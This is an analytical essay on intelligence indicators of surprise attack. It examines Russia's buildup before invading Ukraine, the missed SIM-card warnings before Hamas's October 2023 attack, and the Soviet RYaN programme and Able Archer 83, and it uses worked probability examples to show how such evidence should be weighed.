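Russian forces began gathering again in September 2021. CSIS's *Moscow's Continuing Ukrainian Buildup* describes troops and equipment of the 41st Army pouring into Yelnya, more than 2,000 miles from their home in Novosibirsk. According to Zabrodskyi and colleagues, troops on the border that autumn had orders to spend nine months away from barracks. Anyone who obtained those orders could have ruled out an ordinary exercise, but not a long deployment meant as a threat, like India's in 2002.

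| Preparation | Spring 2021 | September 2021 to February 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Troops near Ukraine | 80,000 to 120,000 | About 112,000 in late January, 150,000 by mid-February |
| Field hospitals | At least one, near Voronezh | Medical units reported in December; hospitals in several regions by 9 February |
| Blood | No known report | American officials reported it on 28 January; Ukraine denied it |
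| Ammunition | Too little for an invasion, according to American officials | Large stocks in Belarus after the September exercise, but Polish intelligence thought troops there were short |
| Bridging | Mine-clearing vehicles; few reports of bridges | Bridge units in Belarus by 31 January; a bridge over the Pripyat by 15 February |
| Fuel | Limited supply support | Fuel supply lines reported in December |
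| National Guard | No known report | A Chechen unit in Belarus by the second week of February |
| Far East troops in Belarus | None | First arrivals by 17 January; about 30,000 Russian troops expected there in all |

Until February 2022, troop numbers were a poor way to tell an exercise from preparations for attack. In late January, Ukraine's defence minister, Oleksiy Reznikov, said that there were about 112,000 troops and that little differed from the previous spring except in Belarus, according to Euromaidan Press' *Reports about Russian blood supplies on Ukraine border may be psyops*. Heavy weapons didn't distinguish the two buildups either. Russia had assembled eleven large landing ships in the Black Sea in April 2021, and it sent six more in early 2022, but the landing that Ukraine feared at Odesa never took place.

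Field hospitals became better evidence of preparations for attack as their number grew. Navy Times' *Feb. 10, 2022* (2022) shows one at Novoozernoye in Crimea on 9 February. Armies sometimes set up hospitals for exercises, but Lee told The Economist's *Ukraine and Russia* that their appearance in different regions around Ukraine was "certainly abnormal".

New videos on 31 January showed bridge units arriving in Belarus, probably from the Far East, according to DFRLab's *Russian War Report*. Two weeks later, engineers built a floating bridge across the Pripyat, a few kilometres from Ukraine and on a route towards Kyiv. The War Zone's *Bridge Appears In Chernobyl Exclusion Zone That Could Give Russia Unique Access* dates it from commercial satellite images, which show cleared banks on 13 February and a finished bridge by 15 February. Axios' *Satellite images show new military bridge near Ukraine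 amid Russian buildup* (2022) has a sharper image from 16 February. An army can practise bridging anywhere, so the bridge's location was more informative than its construction. But the bridge could still have been meant only as a threat, and it appeared just nine days before the attack.

The location of Russia's National Guard, an internal security force that puts down riots, might have been the best indicator on the list for separating an exercise from preparations for attack. Zabrodskyi and colleagues report that the Russian plan assigned the Guard to control protests in occupied towns. Riot police add little to a threat against an army, and an exercise near the border hardly needs them. However, there is little public evidence of where the Guard was before the attack.

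Taipei Times' *The Phone Call* (2026), a reprint of The Guardian's *A war foretold* (2026), draws on more than 100 interviews. It reports that in the second week of February 2022, Ukrainian border guards intercepted a message from the commander of a Chechen unit in Belarus to Ramzan Kadyrov, Chechnya's leader. The commander said his men were in place and would soon be in Kyiv. Most of Kadyrov's fighters formally belong to Russia's National Guard. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, reportedly knew of the recording but remained unconvinced.

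### Allied Resolve

Russia and Belarus said the troops in Belarus were there for a joint exercise, Allied Resolve, whose main phase ran from 10 to 20 February. Analysts could compare this cover story with what the troops were doing.

Neither Russia nor Belarus disclosed how many troops were taking part in their drills in Belarus. Janes' *Russian build-up on Ukrainian border enters new stage* reported that at least 15 units from the Eastern Military District, which covers the Russian Far East, were on the move after 4 January, drawn from all four of the district's armies and the Pacific Fleet. The district's ground forces usually train within the district, but some of these units travelled more than 10,000 km. In early February, NATO expected 30,000 Russian troops in Belarus, its largest estimate for any Russian deployment there since the Cold War, according to Lincoln Daily News' *NATO says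 Russia to have 30,000 troops on drills in Belarus*.

Good Morning America reported that satellite images also showed some units a few dozen miles from Ukraine, outside the areas officially set aside for the exercise. Moscow had said that its troops would leave when the drills ended, but on 20 February Russia and Belarus extended their stay, citing tension in the region. The invasion began four days later.

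These discrepancies were good evidence that Allied Resolve was more than an exercise, but much weaker evidence of an invasion, because moving an army across Russia to a border about 100 km from Kyiv is also a forceful way to threaten Ukraine. *Before the Invasion* (2022), published by the Polish research institute PISM, describes the publicity around the troop movements as an attempt to raise tension in Ukraine and NATO countries.

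In January 2022, Janes estimated that Russia had equipment near Ukraine for 50 to 65 battalion tactical groups, its basic fighting units of several hundred soldiers each, but many of the crews had not arrived. Satellite images of Yelnya on 19 January showed melted snow on the roofs of heated tents and ground trodden to mud, which suggested that crews had begun to arrive there. Janes thought Russia could bring in the rest within about 72 hours. Janes was still waiting to see the airborne forces activate, transport aircraft begin moving troops, and combat aircraft gather at forward bases. An observer who waited for all the indicators might therefore have had only a few days' warning.

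### The blood report

On 28 January 2022, three American officials told Reuters anonymously that Russia had moved blood supplies and other medical materials near Ukraine (*Exclusive-Russia moves blood supplies near Ukraine, adding to U.S. concern, officials say*, 2022). The Pentagon had already mentioned "medical support" in the buildup, but the claim about blood was more specific. Two of the officials said the United States had detected the blood supplies in recent weeks. None of them gave an exact date, and the story did not give the amount or type of blood.

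Current and former officials told Reuters that indicators such as blood supplies were critical for judging whether Russia would be ready to invade if Putin decided to. Ben Hodges, a retired American general, said that blood "doesn't guarantee that there's going to be another attack", but that Russia would not attack without it.

If Hodges was right, confirming that the troops had no blood supplies would have been strong evidence against an imminent invasion. Finding blood supplies was mainly evidence that the buildup was not an exercise, since a government that only wanted concessions might send them too.

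*US officials*, by Bertrand, Liebermann and Chance, reported for CNN the next day that two senior defence officials had also seen indications of the blood supplies. One of them cautioned that the blood was not an absolute indicator of an invasion, only one of many things Washington was watching. CNN had reported in December that Russia was setting up medical units and fuel supplies that could sustain a long conflict, so the blood fitted an existing pattern.

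Ukraine's government denied the story. The defence ministry said that its monitoring had recorded no such activity, that no official source in a partner country had confirmed it, and that such reports were psychological warfare meant to spread panic. The deputy defence minister, Hanna Maliar, wrote on Facebook that the information was "not true".

The ministry's evidence did not fully support its denial, because refrigerated blood is hard to observe from outside and Ukraine could easily have missed it. But the American officials hadn't published any evidence either, so outsiders had to decide which government to trust. DFRLab wrote that, as of 29 January, satellite images and social media videos indicated the movement of blood and other medical aid. This was weak confirmation, since images could hardly show what was in the refrigerators.

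The shelf life of blood could have provided a further test. If Russia had sent ordinary refrigerated red cells, any donated before 13 January would have expired by 24 February. A second delivery in February would have shown that Russia was spending money to stay ready, though it could have done this to prolong a threat.

### Trains going home

On 15 February, Russia's defence ministry announced that some troops had finished their exercises and were returning to base. Over the next two days it published pictures of departing equipment. According to The Moscow Times (2022), the ministry said, without giving numbers, that units were leaving Crimea and that a train was taking tanks to bases 1,000 km away.

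On 16 February 2022, a senior American official said that Russia's claim of a troop withdrawal was false and that Russia had instead added as many as 7,000 troops in recent days. BBC's *Ukraine crisis* reports that, according to the official, some had arrived that day. Axios' *U.S. says Russia's claims of troop withdrawal were "false"* (2022) notes that the official offered no evidence, but adds that satellite images and other open sources showed the buildup continuing. NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, also said that he saw no withdrawal of troops or equipment, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Russia Forces 'A New Normal' on Europe, Stoltenberg Says*.

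The images showed clearly whether vehicles had left a place, but not where they were going. In a set from 13 February published by Air Force Times (2022), combat equipment had gone from Pogonovo, and armour and artillery stood on railway wagons near Yelnya. Those pictures alone would fit a withdrawal, but another showed newly arrived battle groups in formation at Soloti, much closer to Ukraine. An analyst needed pictures of both the old camps and the possible new ones to tell a withdrawal from a move forward.

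A video of one train proved very little, because it could be genuine while far more troops arrived elsewhere. The satellite images showed that Russia was not dismantling its force. They did not confirm the American figure of 7,000 troops, since analysts can count vehicles and tents in such images more reliably than soldiers.

### What the soldiers had been told

Very few Russians knew about the plan. Zabrodskyi and colleagues report that even deputy heads of branches in the General Staff learned of it only days before the invasion, and that combat units received their orders a few hours before crossing the border. Taipei Times, citing two well-connected Russian sources, reports that Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov and Putin's spokesman were not told about it.

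This secrecy misled Ukrainian intelligence even though it was intercepting communications from the troops in southeastern Belarus who would attack Kyiv. It found that these troops did not believe they were going to war. They also weren't preparing for major combat, so Ukraine concluded that they were a diversion, meant to draw its army away from Donbas, the eastern region where it had been fighting Russian-backed forces since 2014.

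Poland's foreign intelligence service had good sources in Belarus and reached much the same conclusion. Its head at the time, Piotr Krawczyk, recalled that most of the troops there were new recruits who "lacked ammunition, fuel, leadership and training". His description may not fit every unit, since elite airborne troops also attacked from Belarus. But it is consistent with the supply shortages that emerged within days, and CSIS's *Russia's Ill-Fated Invasion of Ukraine* attributes Russia's failure to achieve most of its aims partly to significant logistical problems and low combat readiness.

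Washington saw support units that suggested an attack, including hospitals, bridges and reportedly blood supplies, while Kyiv and Warsaw saw front-line soldiers who were plainly unready for a long war. Both observations seem to have been accurate. Russia's planners expected to take control within ten days and then switch to policing the country. An army that expects so little resistance can attack without much of the fuel and ammunition that a careful staff would demand, just as Iraq attacked without an opening bombardment in 1990.

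The secrecy also hampered the attack. Russian units drove towards Kyiv in road columns, as if they were changing bases, with orders to bypass resistance. They outnumbered the Ukrainians north of the city by 12 to 1, according to Zabrodskyi and colleagues, but failed to take Kyiv.

### Why governments disagreed

By December 2021, the American and British governments thought a full invasion was likely. The French and German governments and Zelensky could see the same troops but thought Putin was bluffing. The French ambassador in Kyiv, Etienne de Poncins, later said that his government had the same information about the troops as the Americans and British but disagreed with them about Putin's intentions.

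The United States and Britain also had secret evidence of intent. Two people interviewed for *The Phone Call* cited intercepts from the Russian General Staff directorate that drafts war plans. In early January the United States learned that Russia intended to invade from several directions, land troops at Hostomel airport near Kyiv and assassinate Zelensky. It also knew of lists of Ukrainians to kill or detain, and of others to put in charge. Armies write plans for wars they never fight, so a plan alone proves little. Secret preparations to govern the country afterwards are much harder to explain as a bluff, because a bluff is meant to be seen by the other side.

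The United States shared more of this intelligence than usual, but it often hid its sources. One European foreign minister recalled being asked to take the Americans' word for it. The same minister had believed them in 2003, when they used faulty intelligence to justify invading Iraq.

The third part of the disagreement was about whether an invasion could work. A Western intelligence service had obtained Russian estimates that only 10 percent of Ukrainians would resist. European analysts thought this absurdly low and pointed out that even 10 percent was about 4 million people, more than 25 for every Russian soldier on the border. Maliar also said in January that the force was too small for a full-scale offensive. Ukrainian planners thought the troops north of Kyiv could not surround and capture the city.

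Analysts in Paris were largely right that the Russian army was too small for an invasion, but they misjudged Putin, who evidently believed it was big enough. Grabo's five questions include whether the attacker has enough force and whether the risk is tolerable. From the French point of view, the answers were strong evidence against an invasion. Analysts needed to answer the questions as Putin would, using the reports his officials gave him.

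This example uses invented numbers to show how the three parts could combine. Suppose two analysts agree that the visible preparations are four times as likely before an attack as in a coercive buildup. One starts with a 30 percent chance of attack. The other starts at 5 percent because he thinks an invasion would fail. Each then receives secret evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 10 if the analyst trusts it or 2 if he suspects another intelligence failure like the one over Iraq.

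| | Thinks an invasion could work | Thinks it would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Starting chance of attack | 30% | 5% |
| After the visible preparations | 63% | 17% |
| After secret evidence, if trusted | 94% | 68% |
| After secret evidence, if doubted | 77% | 30% |

On these figures, the analysts disagree sharply even though they interpret the hospitals and bridges in the same way, so another bridge would not have settled the argument. Trusting the secret evidence would have led the sceptic to expect an attack, even with the same view of the Russian army's chances.

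Washington forecast the invasion correctly but misjudged how the war would go. American and British officials expected Russia to take Kyiv quickly, overestimating the Russian army much as Putin did. This mistake probably made the forecast of an invasion easier to believe. Some European services had a better idea of how the war would go, which contributed to their mistaken doubts that Russia would invade.

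Ukraine's leaders had their own reasons to doubt the warnings. Zelensky feared that talk of war would cause panic and wreck the economy even without a Russian attack, and he suspected that Putin wanted this. His chief of staff, Andriy Yermak, was often in touch with a senior Kremlin official, Dmitry Kozak, who seems not to have known about the invasion plan until three days before the attack. If Kozak reassured Yermak, he was probably sincere, which made him more convincing, but his sincerity did not make the reassurance better evidence of Russia's plans.

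Poland changed its view in the last two weeks before the invasion, partly because of new intelligence about the troops in Belarus. Paris and Berlin came to accept that Russia might take some military action, but not that it would try to capture Kyiv. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service flew to Kyiv on the evening of 23 February for meetings the next day, and Polish intelligence had to help get him out.

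Ukraine's armed forces made some preparations without waiting for the politicians to agree. Military intelligence officers rented safe houses in Kyiv under the pretence of a month-long training exercise, which they extended when no attack had come by mid-February. The army's commander, Valerii Zaluzhnyi, wanted martial law so that he could move troops, but Zelensky's security council refused it on 22 February. Most of the units sent to defend Kyiv began moving only about seven hours before the invasion, and many were not in position when it started. But the army began dispersing its ammunition a week before the invasion, and it moved aircraft and air defences in the final hours. Russia's opening strikes hit 75 percent of Ukraine's fixed defence sites within two days, but Ukraine had already moved much of what it needed to keep fighting.

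## Indicators that mislead: earlier activations and badly chosen lists

In February 2022, Russia's field hospitals were good evidence of a coming attack partly because observers had seen so few of them the previous spring. An indicator becomes weaker evidence if it keeps appearing and no attack follows. It may also be useless from the start if the people who listed it misunderstood how the adversary would attack. Israel had both problems the night before Hamas attacked in October 2023.

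### SIM cards in Gaza

Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza, gave its Nukhba commandos Israeli SIM cards so that their phones would work inside Israel. Ilnai (2026), in *The secret mechanism that left the IDF asleep on Oct. 7*, reports that the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, had spent years on an operation to plant these cards. The Shin Bet could not see an unused card, but could see it as soon as somebody switched it on.

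Switching on Israeli SIM cards in Gaza can be a sign of a coming attack, since a Gazan fighter has little use for an Israeli phone network unless he is going to Israel, but fighters also test their equipment. According to Shin Bet's *Communiqué à la presse* (2025), a French translation of the findings of its inquiry, Hamas switched on 38 cards during the Jewish autumn holidays of 2022 and 37 during Ramadan in 2023, and no attack followed either time. It gradually switched on about 45 between the evening of 5 October 2023 and 4:30 a.m. on 7 October.

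Other accounts give different numbers. According to The Jerusalem Post, an Israeli television panellist claimed there were 1,000 cards, but the army and the Shin Bet called this false. In *'The errors didn't begin on Oct. 7'*, Ilnai (2024) writes that Hamas activated far more cards than on earlier occasions, and over a wider area. The official figures don't support the claim that it activated far more cards. Israel Hayom (2025) says Hamas had already activated all 45 by 5 October, but the Shin Bet's text gives 45 as the total a day and a half later.

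The table combines the Shin Bet's findings with a timeline that The Jerusalem Post drew from the army's inquiry. Yaron Finkelman led Southern Command, which was responsible for the Gaza border, and Herzi Halevi was the army's chief of staff.

| Time | What Israeli officials did or concluded |
|---|---|
| 5 October, evening | The Shin Bet told the army about active cards in northern Gaza |
| 6 October, 9 p.m. | Finkelman learned of a wave of activations |
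| 9 to 11:30 p.m. | Intelligence officers reassured commanders that this had happened many times before |
| Midnight | Finkelman and his intelligence officer considered a vague, minor attack, a drill, or a raid by a few dozen men at most, and planned to meet at 10 a.m. |
| About 1 a.m. | The Shin Bet reported worrying signs but judged that Hamas did not want to escalate |
| 2:30 a.m. | Finkelman moved the 10 a.m. meeting to 3 a.m. |
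| 3:03 a.m. | The Shin Bet warned the army, the police and the National Security Council that Hamas might be planning offensive action |
| Between 3:30 and 4:30 a.m. | Halevi discussed the signs by phone with Finkelman and the head of operations |
| 4:30 a.m. | The head of the Shin Bet and his senior staff considered a local raid or kidnapping |
| 6:29 a.m. | Hamas attacked |

About 3,000 men crossed the border. They killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostages, according to Michigan Public's *What went wrong?* (2025).

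The 3:03 alert gave no scale or time for an attack. It called the activation unusual, but JNS's *Shin Bet dismissed Hamas SIM card warning hours before Oct. 7* reports that another Shin Bet summary that night called it "not unusual" because Hamas had carried out similar tests the year before. Translations of the 1 a.m. summary also differ. Israel Hayom's English version says Hamas was preparing "for an attack", but the French text and Israel National News say it was preparing for an emergency. The second wording is much less alarming because an emergency could include an Israeli attack on Gaza.

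Accounts also disagree about the times of Halevi's calls. Ilnai reports that an aide phoned Halevi at 3:20 and that a conference call started at 3:30. The Jerusalem Post puts the conference call at 4:00, and Ynetnews' *Hamas used emoji code ahead of Oct. 7 attack, report reveals* mentions a call at 4:30. All three agree that he did not put the border on full alert.

### Why officials expected a drill or a small raid

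Earlier activations were the main reason to expect an exercise. *The signs were there* (Ilnai, 2024) adds Passover 2022 to the two occasions in the Shin Bet's findings and says officials had interpreted all such events as drills. The more worried officials feared a raid because they believed the cards were for a few squads, perhaps 10 to 20 men, who would cross at two or three points. The Shin Bet had obtained Hamas's plan for a mass invasion twice, in 2018 and 2022, but never made it a standard scenario to compare new evidence against.

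Besides the cards, Eyal and Ben Kimon (2026), in *October 7*, list four other signs from that night: unusual movements among rocket units, changes in the deployment of anti-tank forces, suspicious activity by senior Hamas officials, and movement near a bunker of Mohammed Deif, Hamas's military commander. They write that Israeli intelligence detected Deif entering an underground shelter. But their Hebrew report of the same day says that Israeli intelligence had not identified Deif himself with certainty and had only signs that Hamas was putting the shelter into use.

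Officials explained each sign separately. The cards could be part of a drill. The other movements could mean that Hamas feared an Israeli assassination, since details of a cabinet discussion on the subject had leaked, according to Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*. The second explanation had some basis, since documents that Israel later captured show that Hamas did fear an Israeli attack just after the holidays.

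But neither explanation accounts for all five signs. A frightened Hamas would hide its commander and move its rockets, but it would not need Israeli SIM cards unless it planned to raid Israel in reply. A communications drill would explain the cards but hardly the shelter. A planned attack would explain all five. Officials judged the signs one at a time, so they did not have to ask how likely a drill and a scare were to happen on the same night. Two of the abnormal signs that military intelligence had noticed also never reached the Shin Bet's analysts.

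### How much repetition should weaken a signal

An example with invented probabilities shows how earlier activations should change an estimate. Suppose that the chance of an attack on any night is 1 in 1,000, and that the cards would come on before 90 percent of attacks. An analyst who has never seen an activation guesses that the cards would also come on during 1 peaceful night in 1,000. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9/0.001, or 900. As the analyst sees more activations without attacks, he or she replaces the guess with a count of them.

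| How often the cards come on without an attack | Likelihood ratio | Chance of attack after an activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 night in 1,000 | 900 | 47% |
| 3 times in 540 nights | 162 | 14% |
| Once every three weeks | 19 | 2% |

The middle row uses the three earlier activations for which Israeli accounts give dates, over the roughly 540 nights between Passover 2022 and October 2023. The bottom row assumes that such activity occurred every few weeks, based on a remark that Ynetnews reports from the discussion that ended at 11:30 p.m. In both cases the activity had happened before, but the chance of attack is seven times higher in the middle row. Officials needed to know how often it had happened and how many of those occasions resembled this one.

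Even in the bottom row, an attack is about 19 times as likely on a night with an activation as on an ordinary night. The similar size of the earlier activations doesn't change this, because if Hamas switches on about 40 cards for both tests and attacks, seeing 45 cannot show which is under way.

The other signs should have raised the estimate again. If together they were five times as likely before an attack as on a peaceful night with active cards, they would raise the estimate from 14 percent to about 45 percent, or from 2 percent to about 9 percent. The factor of five may be too high, because Hamas's fear of an Israeli strike could have produced most of these signs.

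### Were the earlier activations harmless?

Some of the earlier activations may have been preparations for a real attack rather than harmless tests. Minutes of Hamas meetings, described in a New York Times report reprinted by The Spokesman-Review, show that Hamas first planned its attack for the autumn of 2022, when it switched on 38 cards. According to Israel Hayom, it later emerged that Hamas had considered attacking on both occasions the Shin Bet used for comparison.

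IANS's *Hamas onslaught was originally planned for April 5* relays an Israeli television report that Hamas meant to attack on the eve of Passover 2023, which fell during Ramadan. Israel noticed early signs and raised its alert, Hamas called off the attack, and the army recorded a false alarm. The story comes from unnamed soldiers, so it is weaker evidence than the minutes. If it is right, the indicator had worked, but Israeli analysts trusted it less as a result. The Dutch had made a similar mistake in 1940, when Hitler's postponements discredited an informant who had been right each time.

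Officials could not have known this in October 2023, but they could have recorded the earlier activations as unexplained rather than harmless. An analyst who thinks there is a one-in-three chance that a past activation was an abandoned attack should not count it as a full false alarm.

Egypt used repeated exercises before 1973 to accustom Israel to troops on the Suez Canal. Hamas probably did not switch on its SIM cards for that purpose, since by Ilnai's account it did not know Israel was watching them. Repetition can weaken an indicator whether or not the adversary intends it, and China's repeated drills around Taiwan may have the same effect.

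### Did the earlier activations justify the response?

The earlier activations gave officials good reason to doubt that an attack was coming, but they did not justify leaving the border garrison asleep. If the chance of attack at each activation was 14 percent, waking the soldiers every time would mean about seven alerts for each real attack. At 2 percent it would mean more than 50, which would be tiresome but still a small burden if an alert only requires soldiers to get dressed and man their posts. The Gaza Division had 671 soldiers on duty that holiday, and 157 of them died in the fighting.

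A full alert would have had greater drawbacks. Earlier in 2023 the division's commander had sent out ambushes, helicopters and drones in response to a warning, but no attack came. Officials also feared that Hamas would notice unusual movements, work out that Israel could see the SIM cards and stop using them. An Israeli source told Ilnai that a single tank out of place could make Hamas suspicious.

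Halevi therefore ordered quiet precautions. He approved another drone and asked for troops at a beach and at the mouth of a known tunnel, but no troops went to either place. The head of operations told his staff to prepare as cautiously as possible to protect the sources. That may have been a defensible choice for a raid by 20 men. But the army's inquiry concluded that it could have raised readiness without exposing its sources. This seems right, since nobody in Gaza could see soldiers getting dressed inside a base. The commission that investigated Israel's failure in 1973 had warned that sources lose all value if a government won't use them when it needs them.

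### The phones that did not disappear

Southern Command's intelligence officer consulted a list of indicators that night. The most important item concerned the commandos' ordinary phones, which Israel also monitored. Ilnai explains that the people who compiled the list expected the Nukhba to approach the border through tunnels, where their phones would lose their signal. At about 3 a.m. Finkelman learned that the phones were still in range and the men seemed to be following their normal routine.

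The expectation had some basis, since two Nukhba platoons had entered such tunnels during the fighting of May 2021. But Israel had bombed both tunnels and killed the men inside, which gave Hamas a good reason to change its approach. In 2023 most of the attackers received their orders only at about 4 a.m., during prayers at mosques, and crossed the border above ground.

If phones disappeared before 90 percent of raids and almost never otherwise, finding them in place would cut a 14 percent chance of attack to less than 2 percent. But before this attack the phones were certain to be in range at 3 a.m., because the men carrying them did not yet know they were going to war. Finding them there was about as likely with an attack coming as without one, a likelihood ratio of about 1, so the estimate should have stayed at 14 percent. Analysts had made the same mistake over Iraq's missing artillery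 in 1990.

The Shin Bet had its own warning model, which it had updated two months earlier for the holidays. According to the Shin Bet, its staff did not use the model that night.

### RYaN

Soviet intelligence ran a much larger programme that relied on badly chosen indicators in the 1980s. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told a conference of its officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war. The KGB and Soviet military intelligence then began a joint search for signs of a surprise attack. They called the search RYaN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack.

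The best-known list is in instructions that the KGB sent to its London office in February 1983. Oleg Gordievsky, an officer there who was secretly working for Britain, copied them, and later published them with the historian Christopher Andrew in *Instructions from the Centre* (1991). The London officers were to watch, among other things:

- lit windows and parked cars at government buildings, in and out of working hours;
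- places to which officials and their families might be evacuated;
- civil defence shelters;
- blood donor centres and the price of blood;
- leaders of churches and heads of banks, who might know of an attack in advance.

The KGB thought that governments preparing for war would buy more blood and pay more for it. But British donors gave their blood free, so there was no price to watch. The Soviet Union paid some of its own donors, and whoever wrote the list seems to have assumed that a capitalist country would too. The KGB's interest in bankers came from the Marxist idea that they really ran Britain.

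Blood donation was also a poor indicator of the kind of war the KGB feared, because a government planning a surprise nuclear strike would have little reason to appeal publicly for donors.

By 1984 the KGB had a catalogue of 292 indicators, which researchers later found in East German archives. A longer list does not help if many of its items are common in peacetime. It produces more sightings, such as London offices lit at night, and a reader in Moscow who doesn't know how often these occur may mistake them for evidence of preparations for attack.

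### What officers sent back

Gordievsky says that he and his colleagues in London did not believe an attack was coming. They reported alarming details anyway, because Moscow had asked for them and an officer who sent nothing looked lazy. Moscow took the reports as confirmation and asked for more. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, wrote in his memoirs that he considered the work a waste of time but could not refuse it.

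This habit of false reporting would have weakened even a good list of indicators. Suppose, with invented numbers, that blood collection rises before 90 percent of attacks and in 10 percent of peaceful fortnights. If officers who see no rise still report one half the time, the likelihood ratio falls from 9 to about 1.7. Moscow could have discovered the problem by asking for plain counts every fortnight, including when nobody was worried.

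### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staffs practised the change from conventional to nuclear war. They moved to wartime command posts, simulated rising alert levels and used new message formats to request and authorise nuclear strikes. NATO held a similar exercise every year, but relations with the Soviet Union were unusually bad in 1983. The Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner in September, and the United States was about to deploy new nuclear missiles in West Germany.

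According to Gordievsky, the KGB sent its offices an urgent telegram on the night of 8 to 9 November, wrongly reporting that American bases had gone on alert. The KGB suggested that the Americans might be tightening security after the bombing of their barracks in Beirut the previous month, or preparing a first strike under cover of the exercise. The second possibility was reasonable to consider, since the Soviet Union itself had used exercises as cover before invading Czechoslovakia.

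Soviet forces also reacted. According to a secret 1990 review by an American presidential advisory board, released in 2015, air units in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert and Soviet air forces suspended ordinary flying from 4 to 10 November. A sudden halt in training is one of Grabo's signs of a coming attack, though that week also included the Soviet Union's main national holiday. Leonard Perroots, the senior intelligence officer of the US Air Force in Europe, noticed some of this activity and advised against raising the American alert level in response. The board considered his advice fortunate but thought he had given it without knowing how worried the Soviets might be.

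Historians still disagree about how close this came to war. The board believed that Soviet fear was genuine and that Washington might have put relations on a hair trigger without meaning to. But the CIA had concluded in a May 1984 estimate that Soviet leaders did not expect an imminent war. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the historian Simon Miles largely agrees with the CIA. Using archives from former Warsaw Pact countries, he argues that RYaN was still under construction in November 1983, that Soviet-bloc intelligence knew the exercise well from earlier years, and that the military response was limited.

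Miles is more persuasive about what the leaders thought. Gordievsky saw only what Moscow sent to its London office, and nobody has produced a record of the Politburo, the Soviet leadership, discussing a coming attack that week. But the alert in the air units is hard to dismiss. Local commanders may have prepared for a strike that their leaders did not expect, which would have been dangerous if the Americans had responded with an alert of their own.

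The Soviet bloc also had a much better source than RYaN's lists. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy, worked at NATO headquarters in Brussels and saw secret documents. He later said he had told his superiors that NATO was not preparing to attack.

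## How well the indicators have worked, and where they are being applied now

The table lists the main cases so far and two American buildups, around Venezuela and Iran, that ended in attacks in early 2026. The second column gives the most revealing signs, whether or not anyone recognised them at the time.

| Case | Most telling signs | What analysts or officials concluded | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
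| Western Europe, 1940 | An informant's dates for the attack | The Dutch had stopped believing them | Germany attacked |
| Pearl Harbor, 1941 | Japan's embassy burned its codes | War was likely, probably in Southeast Asia | Japan also attacked Hawaii |
| Manchuria, 1945 | Months of military trains across Siberia | An attack was possible from August | The Soviet Union attacked |
| Korea, 1950 | Rail disruption and a civil defence rush in China | Some analysts forecast both attacks, but nobody believed them | North Korea attacked, then China |
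| Cuba, 1962 | Moscow stopped leave and some discharges | Moscow announced these steps itself | No attack |
| Israel and Egypt, 1967 | Israel mobilized reservists it could not spare for long | Israel was ready to strike first | Israel attacked |
| Czechoslovakia, 1968 | Reservists and harvest trucks joined the army | Moscow could invade but was probably applying pressure | The Soviet Union invaded |
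| Chinese border, 1969 | Moscow did not call up reservists | Six CIA analysts began between 20 and 85 percent | No attack |
| Egypt and Syria, 1973 | Bridging equipment; Soviet families left | War was unlikely | Both attacked |
| Able Archer, 1983 | None | The KGB considered a first strike possible | The exercise ended |
| Kuwait, 1990 | A force far too large for a limited seizure | Mostly coercion, until the last day | Iraq invaded |
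| Kuwait, 1994 | Republican Guard divisions moved south | Washington sent troops without settling the question | Iraq withdrew |
| India and Pakistan, 2001–02 | Half a million troops and a million mines | War was a serious danger | No attack |
| Ukraine, spring 2021 | Too few hospitals and too little ammunition | An attack was unlikely | No attack |
| Ukraine, 2022 | Hospitals, bridges, reported blood supplies | Washington and London expected an invasion; Paris, Berlin and Kyiv doubted it | Russia invaded |
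| Gaza, 2023 | Israeli SIM cards came on | A drill or a small raid | Hamas attacked in force |
| Iran, June 2025 | American staff left Baghdad | Israel was ready to strike | Israel attacked, then the United States |
| Venezuela, 2025–26 | Jamming aircraft, rescue aircraft, special forces | Missile strikes were likely, an invasion was not | A raid captured the president |
| Iran, 2026 | Tankers, two carriers, American fighters in Israel | A short campaign was likely | A war lasting weeks |

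Attacks followed in 13 of these 19 cases, or 68 percent. The real rate for large military movements is far lower. Attacks are overrepresented in the table because historians and official inquiries study wars, not routine exercises. Able Archer is the only plain exercise in the table, and it is included because people later feared it had nearly started a war.

Selection also distorts the likelihood ratios, but in the other direction, making good indicators look weaker than they are. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 large buildups end in an attack, and that historians write about all 20 of them and about the 10 most alarming of the other 980. Attacks then make up two thirds of the case studies but only 2 percent of the buildups. Suppose also that blood stocks appear before 18 of the attacks and in 20 of the peaceful buildups, for a true likelihood ratio of about 44. If eight of the ten peaceful cases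 that historians describe are among those 20, a reader will think that blood stocks appear in 80 percent of peaceful buildups and will put the ratio at about 1.1.

These cases are better for disproving claims that something never happens. India's mobilization disproves the claim that no government would spend so much just to make a threat, and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait disproves the claim that Iraq would never attack without a bombardment. The table also suggests that attacks rarely come without warning signs, since someone noticed something worrying before all 13. But investigators search harder for overlooked signs after an attack than anyone searches the records of a quiet month.

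### Missing signs or disbelief

Scholars of surprise attack have argued for decades about whether governments fail to anticipate attacks because they lack evidence or because they don't believe it. Roberta Wohlstetter framed this debate in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), which found that American officials had plenty of relevant signals before the attack, but that these were mixed with much more irrelevant or misleading information.

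In a 1978 article on why intelligence failures are inevitable, Richard Betts argued that in the best-known cases, the decision-makers who received intelligence had made the crucial mistake most often, analysts occasionally, and collectors of information seldom. His book *Surprise Attack* (1982) adds that leaders may accept a warning and still respond too late, because mobilizing is expensive and might provoke the war they hope to avoid. He therefore wanted armies that could survive being surprised, and had little faith in reforms meant to end surprise.

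In *Surprise Attack* (1988), Ephraim Kam, a former Israeli intelligence officer, traced the victims' errors from individual analysts through small groups and organisations to political leaders. Analysts form a view of what the enemy wants, then interpret each new report to fit it. James Wirtz found something similar in his 1991 study of the Tet offensive, the communist attack on South Vietnam's cities in 1968. American analysts had useful evidence, but many did not think the enemy would try an attack so likely to fail.

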